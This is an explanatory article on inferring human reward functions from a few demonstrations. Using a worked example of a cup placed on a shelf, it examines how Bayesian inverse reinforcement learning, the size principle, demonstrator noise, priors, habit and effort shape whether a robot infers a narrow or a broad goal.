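# Inferring human reward functions from a few demonstrations: narrow goals and demonstrator noise

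## Learning what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its recorded behaviour. Researchers in robotics and machine learning study it because people can often show a task more easily than they can write down what counts as doing it well. IRL methods represent the goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. They infer this function from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions that a real or simulated person produced while pursuing the goal. A handful of demonstrations usually fits several quite different goals, so every IRL method needs a way to handle this ambiguity.

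### States, actions, policies and rewards

A household robot records a person taking a cup from the kitchen table and putting it on a shelf. A state is a full description of the kitchen at one moment, including where the cup is, whether a hand is holding it, and what else is on the shelf. An action is anything the person can do in that state, such as grasping the cup or letting go. The state and action together determine how probable each next state is. For example, a cup that someone lets go of will usually stay put but occasionally fall. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, including states the robot never recorded, such as one in which the shelf is already full.

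The reward function scores the states. It might give 1 for every moment that the cup stands on the shelf, −10 when the cup is in pieces and 0 otherwise. A policy's value is the expected total reward from following it, normally with a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, formally define this setup, which is called a Markov decision process. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function, whereas IRL searches for the reward function that best explains some behaviour, given a description of the environment that lacks only the reward.

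Many researchers want to infer the reward rather than have a robot copy the person's action in each state, because a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while the reward function still applies. Arora and Doshi credit this argument to Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who defined the problem of inferring rewards from behavior in 1998. If somebody moves the shelf to the opposite wall, a robot repeating the old arm movements will release the cup in mid-air, but "the cup should be on the shelf" remains a usable goal. People can also write the reward by hand, but this can be difficult even for simple tasks. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of inserting a peg into a hole from camera images, where the reward function is already far from trivial.

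### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

If the reward is zero in every state, every policy collects the same total, so whatever the person did was optimal. The all-zero reward therefore explains the cup on the shelf, but it would explain a cup on the floor equally well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found that the set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. To choose among these rewards, they proposed preferring one under which the observed policy outperforms suboptimal policies by as much as possible.

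Excluding the all-zero reward does not help much. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) fixes the scale by describing the reward as a weighted sum of features and requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. This also rules out the all-zero reward, but infinitely many other rewards can still lead to the same optimal behaviour.

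The reward functions that still fit the behaviour can imply very different goals. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a small example in which an agent keeps returning to one state. From there, its next step leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The agent may value the state it returns to, or it may value one of the other two and return only because that is the way there. The behaviour is the same in all three cases. Likewise, the person in the kitchen may want the cup on the shelf, in that exact spot, or merely off the table, and more footage of the same scene may not settle which. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

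One response to the ambiguity is to keep every reward function under which the behaviour is optimal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the usual name for this collection, the feasible set. The test for membership is pass or fail. A candidate reward passes if, in every recorded state, the person chose one of the best actions under that reward.

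Keeping every reward that makes the demonstration optimal shows what the data leave open, but it can rule out the right reward when people make mistakes. Suppose the person absent-mindedly sets the cup on the counter for a moment before she puts it on the shelf. Her real reward, which favours getting the cup to the shelf quickly, now fails the test because the detour was not optimal, while the all-zero reward still passes. A related problem affects methods that look for one reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when demonstrators are imperfect, often no such reward exists.

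### Weighing rewards by Bayes' rule

The main alternative to a pass-or-fail test is to give each candidate reward a probability. Write R for a reward function and D for the demonstrations. Bayes' rule is then

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of the reward function before seeing the demonstrations. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that reward function would have produced these demonstrations. P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability of the reward function after seeing them. P(D) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when comparing two of them. The posterior odds are then the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods, called the Bayes factor. If two goals are the only candidates and start out equally probable, and the demonstrations are four times as probable under one of them, that goal has a posterior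 probability of 0.8 and the other has 0.2.

The likelihood needs a model of how people with a given reward function behave. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect a high total reward, is more likely to take an action the better it is, and does not change her policy along the way. In present-day notation their model is

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, R))

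Here s is the current state and a is the action taken. Q(s, a, R) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect if she takes action a now and acts optimally from then on. The sum runs over every action a′ open to her in state s, and exp is the exponential function. The rationality parameter β, which Ramachandran and Amir write as α, measures how reliably she picks the better option. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, she picks the better one half the time with β = 0, about 73 per cent of the time with β = 1, and about 99.3 per cent of the time with β = 5. As β grows without limit, her chance of error approaches zero. The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics, so a demonstrator who follows it is called Boltzmann-rational. The likelihood of the whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of her successive actions and the probabilities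 of the environment's responses, which are the same under every reward.

Under this model, the all-zero reward makes every action equally likely, so a demonstration of five steps with two options at each has a likelihood of 1/32, about 3 per cent. If another reward makes the person's choice better by 1 at every step, and β = 5, the likelihood under that reward is about 97 per cent. The Bayes factor is then roughly 31 to 1 in its favour over the all-zero reward. A mistake also no longer rules out the true reward. It lowers that reward's likelihood by an amount that depends on β and on how much worse the chosen action was than the alternative.

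In the formula, β always multiplies Q, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling β, and the model cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. The denominator compares the chosen action with a choice set, the alternatives that the modeller assumes the demonstrator had. Ramachandran and Amir wrote it only as a normalising constant. Brown and Niekum write out the sum, which shows that its size depends on the reward function. If a reward makes several actions equally good, the model has to split the probability among them, even for a flawless demonstrator. A Bayesian learner with unlimited β therefore keeps only rewards from the feasible set but still does not weight them all equally.

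Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential rule to whole trajectories, a trajectory being the complete sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Where actions have certain outcomes, their likelihood is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a trajectory, and f(ζ) is a list of its features, each added up along the way. For the cup, these might be the seconds taken, the number of bumps and the time spent on the shelf. The list θ holds one weight for each feature, so θ · f(ζ), the weighted sum of the features, is the trajectory's total reward. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all the trajectories the person could have followed, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no separate β because larger weights have the same effect. The "maximum entropy" in the title refers to how the distribution is derived. Of all the probability distributions whose average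 features match those of the demonstrations, this one adds no further preference between trajectories. Trajectories with the same reward are equally probable, and a trajectory's probability increases exponentially with its reward.

The step-by-step model lacks that property, as Ziebart and colleagues show with three equally good routes between two places. At the first fork, the traveller either takes route 3 or continues to a second fork, where routes 1 and 2 split. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. The step-by-step model divides the probability equally at each fork, so route 3 gets one half and routes 1 and 2 get a quarter each, only because of where the forks are. The step-by-step model therefore compares each demonstrated action with other actions in the same state, while the trajectory model compares the whole demonstration with other complete trajectories.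 The modeller can still choose which trajectories to include in that comparison. In their work on taxi routes, Ziebart and colleagues included only a class of reasonably good routes in the denominator, partly to speed up the calculation.

Either formula can serve as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) treat the demonstrator model as replaceable. Using a different model changes the likelihood function but not the rest of the procedure.

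Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior over reward functions for someone with no idea what to expect. For tasks in which most states matter little, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, both of which peak at a reward of zero for each state. Under a prior that peaks at zero, a reward function that gives 1 to a single state has a higher density than one that gives 1 to ten states, even before the person has demonstrated anything. The original algorithm of Ng and Russell doesn't mention priors, but Ramachandran and Amir prove that it returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when it has a complete and optimal policy to work from.

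### Narrow goals and broad goals

Of two goals that both fit the demonstrations, the narrower is the one that fewer of the possible behaviours satisfy. If the cup could end up in a hundred places in the kitchen and ten of them are on the shelf, "the cup on the shelf" accepts ten final positions and "the cup in this spot" accepts one. The comparison is relative, since "on the shelf" is broad next to "in this spot" and narrow next to "off the table". It also depends on what counts as a possible behaviour. The broadest and narrowest rewards both fit a flawless demonstration perfectly. The broadest is the all-zero reward, which every behaviour satisfies, and the narrowest rewards only an exact repetition of the recorded movement.

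Writers on AI alignment use "narrow value learning" to mean learning to produce the behaviour people want within a limited domain, such as one household task, without expecting the result to hold in unfamiliar circumstances. "Ambitious" value learning, by contrast, tries to infer values that could judge any situation. "Narrow" here describes the domain rather than the goal. A robot that learns only about cups in one kitchen, and correctly infers that cups can go anywhere on the shelf, has learned a broad goal by narrow value learning.

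Inferring a goal that is too narrow or too broad is an easy mistake to miss, because both goals can lead to the same action in the original kitchen. If a plate is later left where the cup used to go, a robot with the narrow goal "the cup in this spot" has no reason to prefer the rest of the shelf to the floor. It might wait or push the plate aside. A goal that is too broad allows outcomes the person doesn't want. A robot that has inferred "the cup off the table" may put the cup in the sink, which the person would have rejected if asked.

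Keeping the whole posterior reduces the first of these errors. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner loses the least value on average by following the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. Suppose the robot gives "this spot" a probability of 0.9 and "anywhere on the shelf" 0.1, and each goal gives a reward of 1 when met. If the spot is occupied, the rest of the shelf still has an average reward of 0.1 and the floor has 0, so the robot puts the cup on the shelf. A penalty above 0.1, say for reaching around the plate, would cancel this advantage, which also shrinks as the posterior moves towards the narrow goal.

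So it matters a good deal which way the posterior moves when there are few demonstrations. The size principle gives a general reason to expect it to move towards the narrow goal. If examples come at random from what a hypothesis allows, a hypothesis that allows fewer things gives each consistent example a higher probability. But a person's actions may not resemble random examples of her goal, and sometimes she really does want that exact spot, in which case the narrow answer is correct. The questions are whether inference from a few optimal or near-optimal demonstrations systematically favours the narrow explanation over the broad one, how the demonstrator's mistakes affect that preference, and which assumptions about priors, alternatives and noise decide the outcome.

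## A worked example: a cup placed on a shelf

Suppose a cup can go in ten places in a kitchen: five spots on a shelf, the table, the counter, the windowsill, the sink and the floor. The narrow goal gives a reward of 1 for the leftmost shelf spot and 0 for anywhere else. The broad goal gives 1 for any shelf spot and 0 for anywhere else. Each demonstration is a single choice among the ten places, so the value of a choice is its reward. A person puts the cup in the leftmost spot every time, and a robot has to work out which goal she has. The example is fictional, and the author calculated all of its figures.

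### Three placements in the same spot

A robot that only checks for consistency cannot rank the two goals. The leftmost spot is a best choice under both, so both are in the feasible set whether the robot sees one placement or a hundred. Ng and Russell's preference for a wide margin selects the narrow goal if the robot measures against the next best place, because the margin is then 1 under the narrow goal and 0 under the broad one. But the rule already selects the narrow goal after the first placement, and the other ninety-nine don't affect the result.

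The placements become evidence about the person's goal once the robot has a model of how she chooses. Suppose she never makes a mistake and picks at random when several places are equally good. She then uses the leftmost spot with probability 1 if her goal is narrow and 1/5 if it is broad, so one placement there gives a Bayes factor of 5 for the narrow goal. If her choices are independent, the factors multiply, to 25 after two placements and 125 after three. Starting from equal priors, the probability of the narrow goal rises from 0.5 to 0.83, then 0.96, then 0.992. After three placements, the expected reward of each other shelf spot is only about 0.008, so even a very small penalty would keep the robot from using those spots when the leftmost one is taken.

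A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes misses. Under the narrow goal one place has weight e^β and nine have weight 1, while under the broad goal five places have weight e^β and five have weight 1. This gives

P(leftmost | narrow) = e^β / (e^β + 9)

P(leftmost | broad) = e^β / (5e^β + 5)

and the Bayes factor for the narrow goal is the ratio of the two:

(5e^β + 5) / (e^β + 9)

| β | P(leftmost), narrow goal | P(leftmost), broad goal | Bayes factor, one placement | Bayes factor, three placements |
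|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 1.59 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 2.56 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 107 |
| no noise | 1 | 0.20 | 5 | 125 |

Almost all of the change comes from the narrow goal. A person who wants only the leftmost spot has nine ways to miss it, so her chance of hitting it depends heavily on how careful she is. With the broad goal, her chance of using that spot only varies between 0.10 and 0.20. For any β above 0, the Bayes factor lies between 1 and 5. In this example, noise therefore weakens the evidence for the narrow goal but never turns it into evidence for the broad one, as long as the cup keeps going to the same spot.

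Low values of β also fit these demonstrations badly. With β = 1, three hits in a row have a probability of about 0.012 under the narrow goal and 0.003 under the broad one. A robot that estimated β along with the goal would soon infer that she is more careful than such low values imply, and the Bayes factor would rise back towards 5 per placement.

### Where the factor of five comes from

The same limit holds for any reward function and any list of options. Write c for the chosen option and R(c) for its reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by exp(βR(c)) gives

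P(c | R) = 1 / Σ exp(β(R(c′) − R(c)))

where the sum runs over every option c′, including c itself. As β grows without limit, each term for a worse option shrinks to 0 and each term for an equally good option stays at 1. If some option is better than c, its term grows without limit and the whole probability goes to 0. So if c is one of the best options under R, its probability tends to 1/n(R), where n(R) is the number of options that tie for best. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior:

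P(R | c) ∝ P(R) / n(R)

A reward under which c is not a best option has a posterior probability of 0. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, state this limit while proving that a robot becomes more confident as it assumes a higher β. After t independent choices in the same situation, the divisor becomes n(R)ᵗ. The narrow goal has n = 1 and the broad goal has n = 5, so the ratio after three placements is 5³.

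This is the size principle applied to rewards. It usually rests on strong sampling, the assumption that examples are drawn at random from within the true concept or goal. The Boltzmann model makes this assumption implicitly, because it gives equally good options equal probability, which has the same effect as drawing a shelf spot at random. Under weak sampling, the factor disappears. For example, if a visitor chose the spots and the person only confirmed that each was acceptable, her answer would have a probability of 1 under both goals, and three answers would not change the odds.

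*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) infers where an agent is heading from a single snapshot of its journey, for example in a grid world with one target square. The method assumes that the snapshot was equally likely to come from any point on the path, so the likelihood of a snapshot given a path is inversely proportional to the path's length. A separate assumption, that agents tend to take actions with higher utility, determines which paths are likely. The size principle applies there because the snapshot is taken at a random moment, whereas in the cup example it requires the person to scatter her cups evenly over the shelf whenever she doesn't mind which spot she uses.

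The count n(R) also depends on the choice set the modeller uses. Dividing the same shelf into ten spots instead of five would give a factor of 10 per placement from the same footage.

### Sharing the prior among many narrow goals

So far the leftmost-spot goal and the broad goal have had equal prior probability. That is hard to justify, because before the first demonstration the robot has no more reason to single out the leftmost spot than any of the other four. A more even-handed prior gives 0.5 to the broad goal and 0.1 to each of the five one-spot goals.

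If the demonstrator makes no mistakes, her first placement, in the leftmost spot, rules out four of the five narrow goals. The remaining one has weight 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the broad goal has weight 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1. The odds of narrow against broad are therefore 1:1, the same as before the placement. The robot has learned which spot she would care about if she cared about one, but not whether she does. A second placement in the same spot moves the odds to 5:1, and a third moves them to 25:1, since the weights are then 0.1 and 0.5 × 1/125 = 0.004. Dividing the prior among five narrow goals cancels the evidence from the first demonstration, and each repetition after that again multiplies the odds by 5.

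Giving all six goals the same prior favours the narrow goals, which together hold 5/6 of the probability before any cup is placed. After one placement, the leftmost-spot goal is five times as probable as the broad goal. This makes the single cup look like strong evidence for a narrow goal, but the narrow goals' combined probability is still 5/6. A prior that is uniform over reward functions gives more weight to whichever kind of goal has more entries on the list, and there are usually more ways to write a narrow goal than a broad one.

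Real goals can also fall between one spot and the whole shelf. She might accept the two spots on the left, or every spot except the one by the stove. The set of spots she accepts could be any of the 31 non-empty sets that the five shelf spots form. If all 31 have equal priors and she makes no mistakes, the first placement again carries no information about how many spots she accepts. The whole-shelf goal stays at 1/31, and the one-spot goals together stay at 5/31, about 16 per cent. After three placements in the leftmost spot, the goal that accepts only that spot has a probability of 56 per cent, and the whole-shelf goal has 0.4 per cent. Goals of intermediate width have the remaining 44 per cent, approximately. The probability that any one other shelf spot is acceptable falls from 52 per cent at the start to 40 per cent after one placement and 16 per cent after three. The placements still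 favour the narrow goal, but much less strongly than the 99.2 per cent obtained with only two goals on the list.

Noise and a divided prior both shift the odds toward the broad goal here. With a prior of 0.5 on the broad goal and 0.1 on each one-spot goal, the odds after three placements favor the leftmost-spot goal over the broad goal by 21:1 if β = 5 and by 3.4:1 if β = 2. If β = 1, the odds are 0.8:1, so the broad goal is still slightly ahead.

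### A cup in a different spot

Suppose she now puts the cup in the second spot from the left. If the robot assumes she never makes mistakes, the likelihood of the leftmost-spot goal drops to 0 and stays there, no matter how many times she later puts the cup in the leftmost spot.

If the demonstrator is noisy, the placement could have been a slip. The placement has probability 1/(e^β + 9) under the narrow goal and e^β/(5e^β + 5) under the broad goal. The Bayes factor for the narrow goal is therefore the earlier factor divided by e^β, or 0.58 at β = 1, 0.35 at β = 2 and 0.03 at β = 5. At β = 1 the robot's beliefs change little, because its model predicts that even a person who wants the leftmost spot will miss it most of the time.

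The order of events doesn't affect the total, so these factors can be multiplied by the ones in the table. Starting from equal priors, after three cups in the leftmost spot and one in the second, the narrow goal is still ahead by 2.3:1 at β = 1, 5.8:1 at β = 2 and 3.4:1 at β = 5. To bring the odds below even, she would have to use the second spot three times at β = 1 or 2, and twice at β = 5. Noise thus weakens the evidence for a narrow goal, but it also means that refuting one takes more demonstrations. The second effect can matter more if the robot has already settled on the wrong spot.

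A cup left on the table is evidence for the narrow goal, even though the table has a reward of 0 under both goals. The probability of leaving the cup in any one spot on the table is 1/(e^β + 9) under the narrow goal and 1/(5e^β + 5) under the broad one, which gives the same ratio as for a cup in the leftmost spot. At β = 2, this favours the narrow goal by 2.56:1. A careless person with the broad goal has five good places to put the cup and usually chooses one of them, so she misses the shelf only 12 per cent of the time. With the narrow goal and the same β, she misses it 31 per cent of the time. A robot that allows for mistakes therefore counts a missed shelf as evidence that the target was small. This is sensible only if her slips really do become rarer when more places are acceptable. If she leaves the cup on the table because the phone rang, the number of good spots on the shelf did not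 affect her mistake.

### How often a false narrow goal can win

Repeated placements in one spot always favour the narrow goal under this model. Whether the robot is "systematically" biased depends on how often it would be misled if it watched many people who have the broad goal and pick spots at random. Such a person will rarely use the same spot three times.

There is a general limit. Let T be the true goal and F a false rival that the robot fixed in advance. Suppose also that the demonstrator model is correct, so that P(D | T) really is the frequency with which people with goal T produce the record D. Take all the records for which the Bayes factor P(D | F)/P(D | T) is at least K. For each of them, P(D | T) is at most P(D | F)/K. Adding these up gives

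P(Bayes factor ≥ K | T) ≤ (1/K) × Σ P(D | F) ≤ 1/K

because the probabilities of different records under F cannot add up to more than 1. A false rival reaches a Bayes factor of 125 with probability at most 1/125.

The robot cannot raise its chance of being misled above 1/K by checking after every demonstration and stopping as soon as the factor reaches K. Records that end when the factor first reaches K are mutually exclusive, so the same sum applies to them. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) calls 1/K the universal bound on misleading evidence and notes that it holds even with infinitely many looks at the data. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces the general result to Jean Ville, who in 1939 studied non-negative quantities that start at 1 and whose expected next value always equals the present one. The Bayes factor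 for a false rival is such a quantity. If the person has the broad goal and makes no errors, each placement multiplies the factor for the leftmost spot by 5 with probability 1/5 and by 0 with probability 4/5, so the average multiplier is 1.

The bound is exact in this noise-free case, because the factor reaches 125 only if the first three cups all land in the leftmost spot, which has a probability of 1/125. With noise, the true risk is lower than the bound. At β = 2, the bound on the chance of reaching the three-placement factor of 16.8 is 6.0 per cent, while the actual chance of reaching it in three placements is 2.6 per cent. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* gives a large-sample approximation in which the worst-case probability of reaching K = 8 at a fixed sample size is about 2 per cent, compared with a bound of 12.5 per cent.

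It matters a great deal that the robot chose the rival in advance. Wherever a flawless person puts the first cup, the goal "exactly that spot" gains a Bayes factor of 5 over the broad goal, so a rival chosen afterwards could gain that factor every time instead of one time in five. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on the philosophy of statistics, makes the same objection with a pack of cards. Someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. The hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds now has 52 times the likelihood of the hypothesis that the deck is normal, and some such trick deck would have had the same advantage whatever the card. The post treats the need to appeal to prior beliefs here as a failing of the likelihood ratio as an account of evidence. That is a fair complaint against anyone who reports the ratio alone. But a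 Bayesian robot also has a prior, and the divided prior deals with the problem, since the 52 trick decks have to share whatever probability the robot gives to trick decks in general.

The bound for a whole set of rivals also has a simple form. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, combines all the false hypotheses into one mixture and allows them to have unequal priors. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the probability that its posterior ever falls to p or below is at most

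p/(1 − p) × (prior odds in favour of the false hypotheses)

whatever rule decides when to stop collecting data. With half the prior on the broad goal, the prior odds are 1. After three cups in any one spot the posterior of the broad goal is 1/26, so p/(1 − p) is 1/25. A flawless person with the broad goal uses some spot three times in a row with probability 5 × 1/125, which is also 1/25. Fowlie contrasts this with p-values, which an experimenter can push as low as she likes by sampling for long enough. A robot that keeps asking for cups until it is nearly sure of a false narrow goal will usually wait forever.

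If the robot's model is correct, its preference for narrow goals is justified. If half the people in a town have the broad goal and the other half want one particular spot, then among those who put three cups in the same spot, people with the narrow goal outnumber the others by 25 to 1. The robot computes the same ratio. It will be wrong about some individuals, but no more often than its probabilities imply.

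### Habit

Now suppose the person has the broad goal but always uses the leftmost spot out of habit, so three cups go there with probability 1. The robot still calculates odds of 5³, or 125:1, for the narrow goal, which she doesn't have. The proof of the 1/K bound doesn't cover this case because it requires P(D | T) to be the real frequency of her behaviour, which is 1, and the model uses 1/125. The error grows with more footage, and after ten cups the computed Bayes factor is almost 10 million.

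The robot wrongly counts each placement as independent evidence. Suppose people with the broad goal pick a shelf spot at random once and then stick with it. Under that goal, the first cup goes in the leftmost spot with probability 1/5, as before, but if it does, each later cup goes there with probability 1. The correct Bayes factor for the leftmost-spot goal over the broad goal is then 5 after one cup and still 5 after a hundred. With the prior divided among five one-spot goals, the odds are 1:1 after the first cup and stay there. A person with a fixed habit and a person who insists on one spot behave identically in this kitchen, so the robot can't tell them apart by watching more placements.

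Habits of this kind are common. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing. The participants' reports indicated that habit had triggered 65 per cent of the behaviours and that 76 per cent were in line with what they intended. Much everyday behaviour must therefore be both habitual and intended. This is the awkward case for the robot, because the person is getting what she wants and nothing about her choice looks like an error. The figures rest on self-report and don't measure how often a person repeats the same option among several equally good ones, so they can't be applied directly to the cup example.

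A more direct challenge to random tie-breaking comes from experiments on choice. In Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, 200 people recruited online learned which of three keys earned a reward for each of several pictures. Their choices leaned towards keys they pressed often across all the pictures, and the lean grew stronger under time pressure. The explanation that Lai and Gershman test is that remembering a separate response for every situation is costly, so people save effort by falling back on their usual ones. Their choice rule is

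P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a) + log P(a))

where P(a) is how often the person takes action a overall. Since exp(log P(a)) is simply P(a), the rule multiplies each Boltzmann weight by the action's general popularity. When several actions are equally good, a person who follows it chooses among them in proportion to how often she uses them already. If the leftmost spot accounts for 80 per cent of her use of the shelf, a flawless broad-goal person puts the next cup there with probability 0.8. The correct Bayes factor for the narrow goal is then 1.25 for one cup and 1.95 for three, not 125.

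Liu and Gershman (2025) point out in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* that this rule reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann formula only when P(a) is the same for every action. They also model people as considering only a few actions when many are available. If she considers only two spots on the shelf and uses them equally often, the true factor is 2 per cup, or 8 after three cups. These experiments used small, artificial tasks, and a preference among keys may not carry over to places on a shelf. But they do show that the assumption that people break ties at random can be false.

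Research on movement suggests that people are especially likely to repeat a choice when the options are equally good. *Shifts of the point-of-change can be attributed to a lower mechanical cost* (Schütz and Schack, 2020) reviews studies in which people could grasp an object overhand or underhand. People reused their previous grip only within a "range of indifference", where both grips suited them equally well. The five shelf spots are such a range for a person with the broad goal. The size principle's factor of 5 comes entirely from ties like these, where people have the least reason to change what they did last time.

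The size of this carry-over depends on the task. Schütz and Schack had people catch golf balls that rolled down one of nine lanes. Right-handers used their right hand for 58.1 per cent of catches when successive balls moved leftwards across the lanes and 55.0 per cent when they moved rightwards. The difference is small, but the averages include lanes where the choice of hand was obvious. Schütz (2025), in *Which factors influence plan reuse in a sequential posture selection task?*, measured how people turned their hand when opening a column of drawers one after another. Each posture was a blend of the best posture for that drawer and the posture used for the previous one. The previous posture made up 13.1 per cent of the blend when the drawers were close together and 7.7 per cent when they were twice as far apart. An earlier study that Schütz describes found 20.0 per cent reuse for drawers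 opened in order and 2.0 per cent for drawers opened in random order.

These results suggest that three demonstrations of placing a cup are less informative when done one after another than when done on different days with other chores in between. Spacing out the demonstrations would not remove a long-standing habit, though, and a robot that learns from everyday footage would mostly encounter long-standing habits.

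A robot can avoid overconfidence by allowing for habits. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.1 to a broad-goal person picking one spot at random and keeping to it, and 0.9 to her picking afresh each time. Under the broad goal, the probability of three cups in the leftmost spot is then 0.1 × 1/5 + 0.9 × 1/125, or 0.027, and the Bayes factor falls from 125 to 37. However many more cups she puts there, the factor never exceeds 50. With the divided prior, the odds for the narrow goal never exceed 10:1, or 2:1 if half of all broad-goal people have a fixed spot. The cap depends only on how common habits are, so even a rough estimate would keep the robot from reaching the absurd odds of 10 million to 1.

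Occasional departures from the habit don't necessarily save a robot that has no such allowance. If the robot assumes flawless choices, one cup in another shelf spot refutes the narrow goal. If it assumes noise, it can dismiss such cups as slips. Take a person with the broad goal who always uses the shelf, and let h be the share of her cups that go in the leftmost spot. Each cup there multiplies the odds for the narrow goal by the Bayes factor B from the table, and each cup in another shelf spot multiplies them by B/e^β. In the long run the odds grow without limit if

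h > 1 − (ln B)/β

This threshold is 54 per cent at β = 1, 53 per cent at β = 2 and 69 per cent at β = 5. If a person puts six cups in ten in her favourite spot and is happy to put the other four elsewhere on the shelf, a robot with β = 2 will eventually infer that only the favourite spot counts. Here the allowance for mistakes makes the robot more likely to infer the wrong narrow goal.

### Convenience

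The leftmost spot may also just be the nearest one. People respond to small differences in effort that have little to do with the purpose of the task. In Schütz and Schack's ball-catching experiment, right-handers used their right hand for 56.3 per cent of the balls even when the lanes came in random order, and left-handers used their left hand for 55.5 per cent. Both groups reached across the middle of the table with the stronger hand, although reaching across takes longer and is less precise. Schütz and Schack attribute this to the lower mechanical effort of moving the dominant arm.

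Suppose that reaching any shelf spot other than the leftmost reduces the person's reward by 0.2. If she has the broad goal and never makes a mistake, she always uses the leftmost spot, because it gives her a reward of 1 rather than 0.8. The correct Bayes factor for the narrow goal is therefore 1, as it would be for any penalty above 0. With β = 5, she uses the leftmost spot 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent without the penalty. A robot that includes the penalty would compute a factor of 2.4 per cup and about 14 after three cups, while a robot that leaves it out would compute 4.75 and 107.

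Including effort also changes the effect of noise. When the robot omits effort, the factor for the narrow goal rises steadily towards 5 as the robot assumes a more reliable demonstrator. When it includes effort, the factor rises at first but then falls back towards 1, reaching 1.07 at β = 20, because a very reliable person with the broad goal also takes the easiest spot nearly every time. A robot that assumes a reliable demonstrator but omits her effort therefore draws its strongest conclusions from the behaviour that provides the least evidence. More footage won't reveal the omission if she always starts from the left end of the shelf.

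## How people generalise from a few examples

The factor of 5 per cup comes from the size principle, which cognitive scientists developed to explain how people learn a concept or a word from a few examples. Theorists of language acquisition had earlier proposed the subset principle, under which a learner adopts the smallest language that fits what she has heard. They proposed it because a child who hears only correct sentences never meets a counterexample to a grammar that allows too much. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, describe the size principle as a softer, statistical version of this rule. The subset principle selects the narrowest hypothesis after a single example, whereas under the size principle the preference for narrow hypotheses starts out weak and grows with each consistent example, and prior beliefs can outweigh it.

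### The number game

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, tested the principle on eight people with a game about numbers. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The players saw one or four randomly chosen numbers that the program accepted, and then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. In the model, a hypothesis h is a set of numbers, such as the even numbers, and |h| is how many numbers it contains. The likelihood of n examples X is

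P(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

if h contains all the examples, and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the program accepts a new number is the total posterior probability of all the hypotheses that contain it.

Suppose there are only three possible rules, with equal priors. The program accepts 60, and then also 80, 10 and 30.

| Rule | Numbers it accepts | Probability after 60 | Probability after all four |
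|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of ten | 10 | 59% | 94% |
| Multiples of five | 20 | 29% | 5.9% |
| Even numbers | 50 | 12% | 0.15% |

The probability that the program accepts 55 falls from 29 per cent to about 6 per cent, although all four examples are multiples of five.

The players' ratings changed in a similar way. After a single example, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, slightly higher for those that resembled the example. Given 60, they rated 50 higher than 51 and 63 higher than 43. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they rated multiples of ten near 1 and other numbers near 0, and after 16, 8, 2 and 64 they did the same for powers of two. But 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit no simple rule, and after these the ratings fell gradually with distance, dropping below 0.5 about 2 or 3 above the largest example and below the smallest.

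The sizes of the competing hypotheses explain this difference. There are 50 even numbers but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so four examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 4,800 to 1. "Numbers from 16 to 23" contains 8 numbers and "numbers from 15 to 24" contains 10, so four examples favour the narrower interval by only 2.4 to 1. People therefore settle on a narrow hypothesis quickly when the next candidate is much broader, and slowly when there are many candidates of similar width. In the cups example, adding the other sets of shelf spots to the list likewise weakened the case for the leftmost one.

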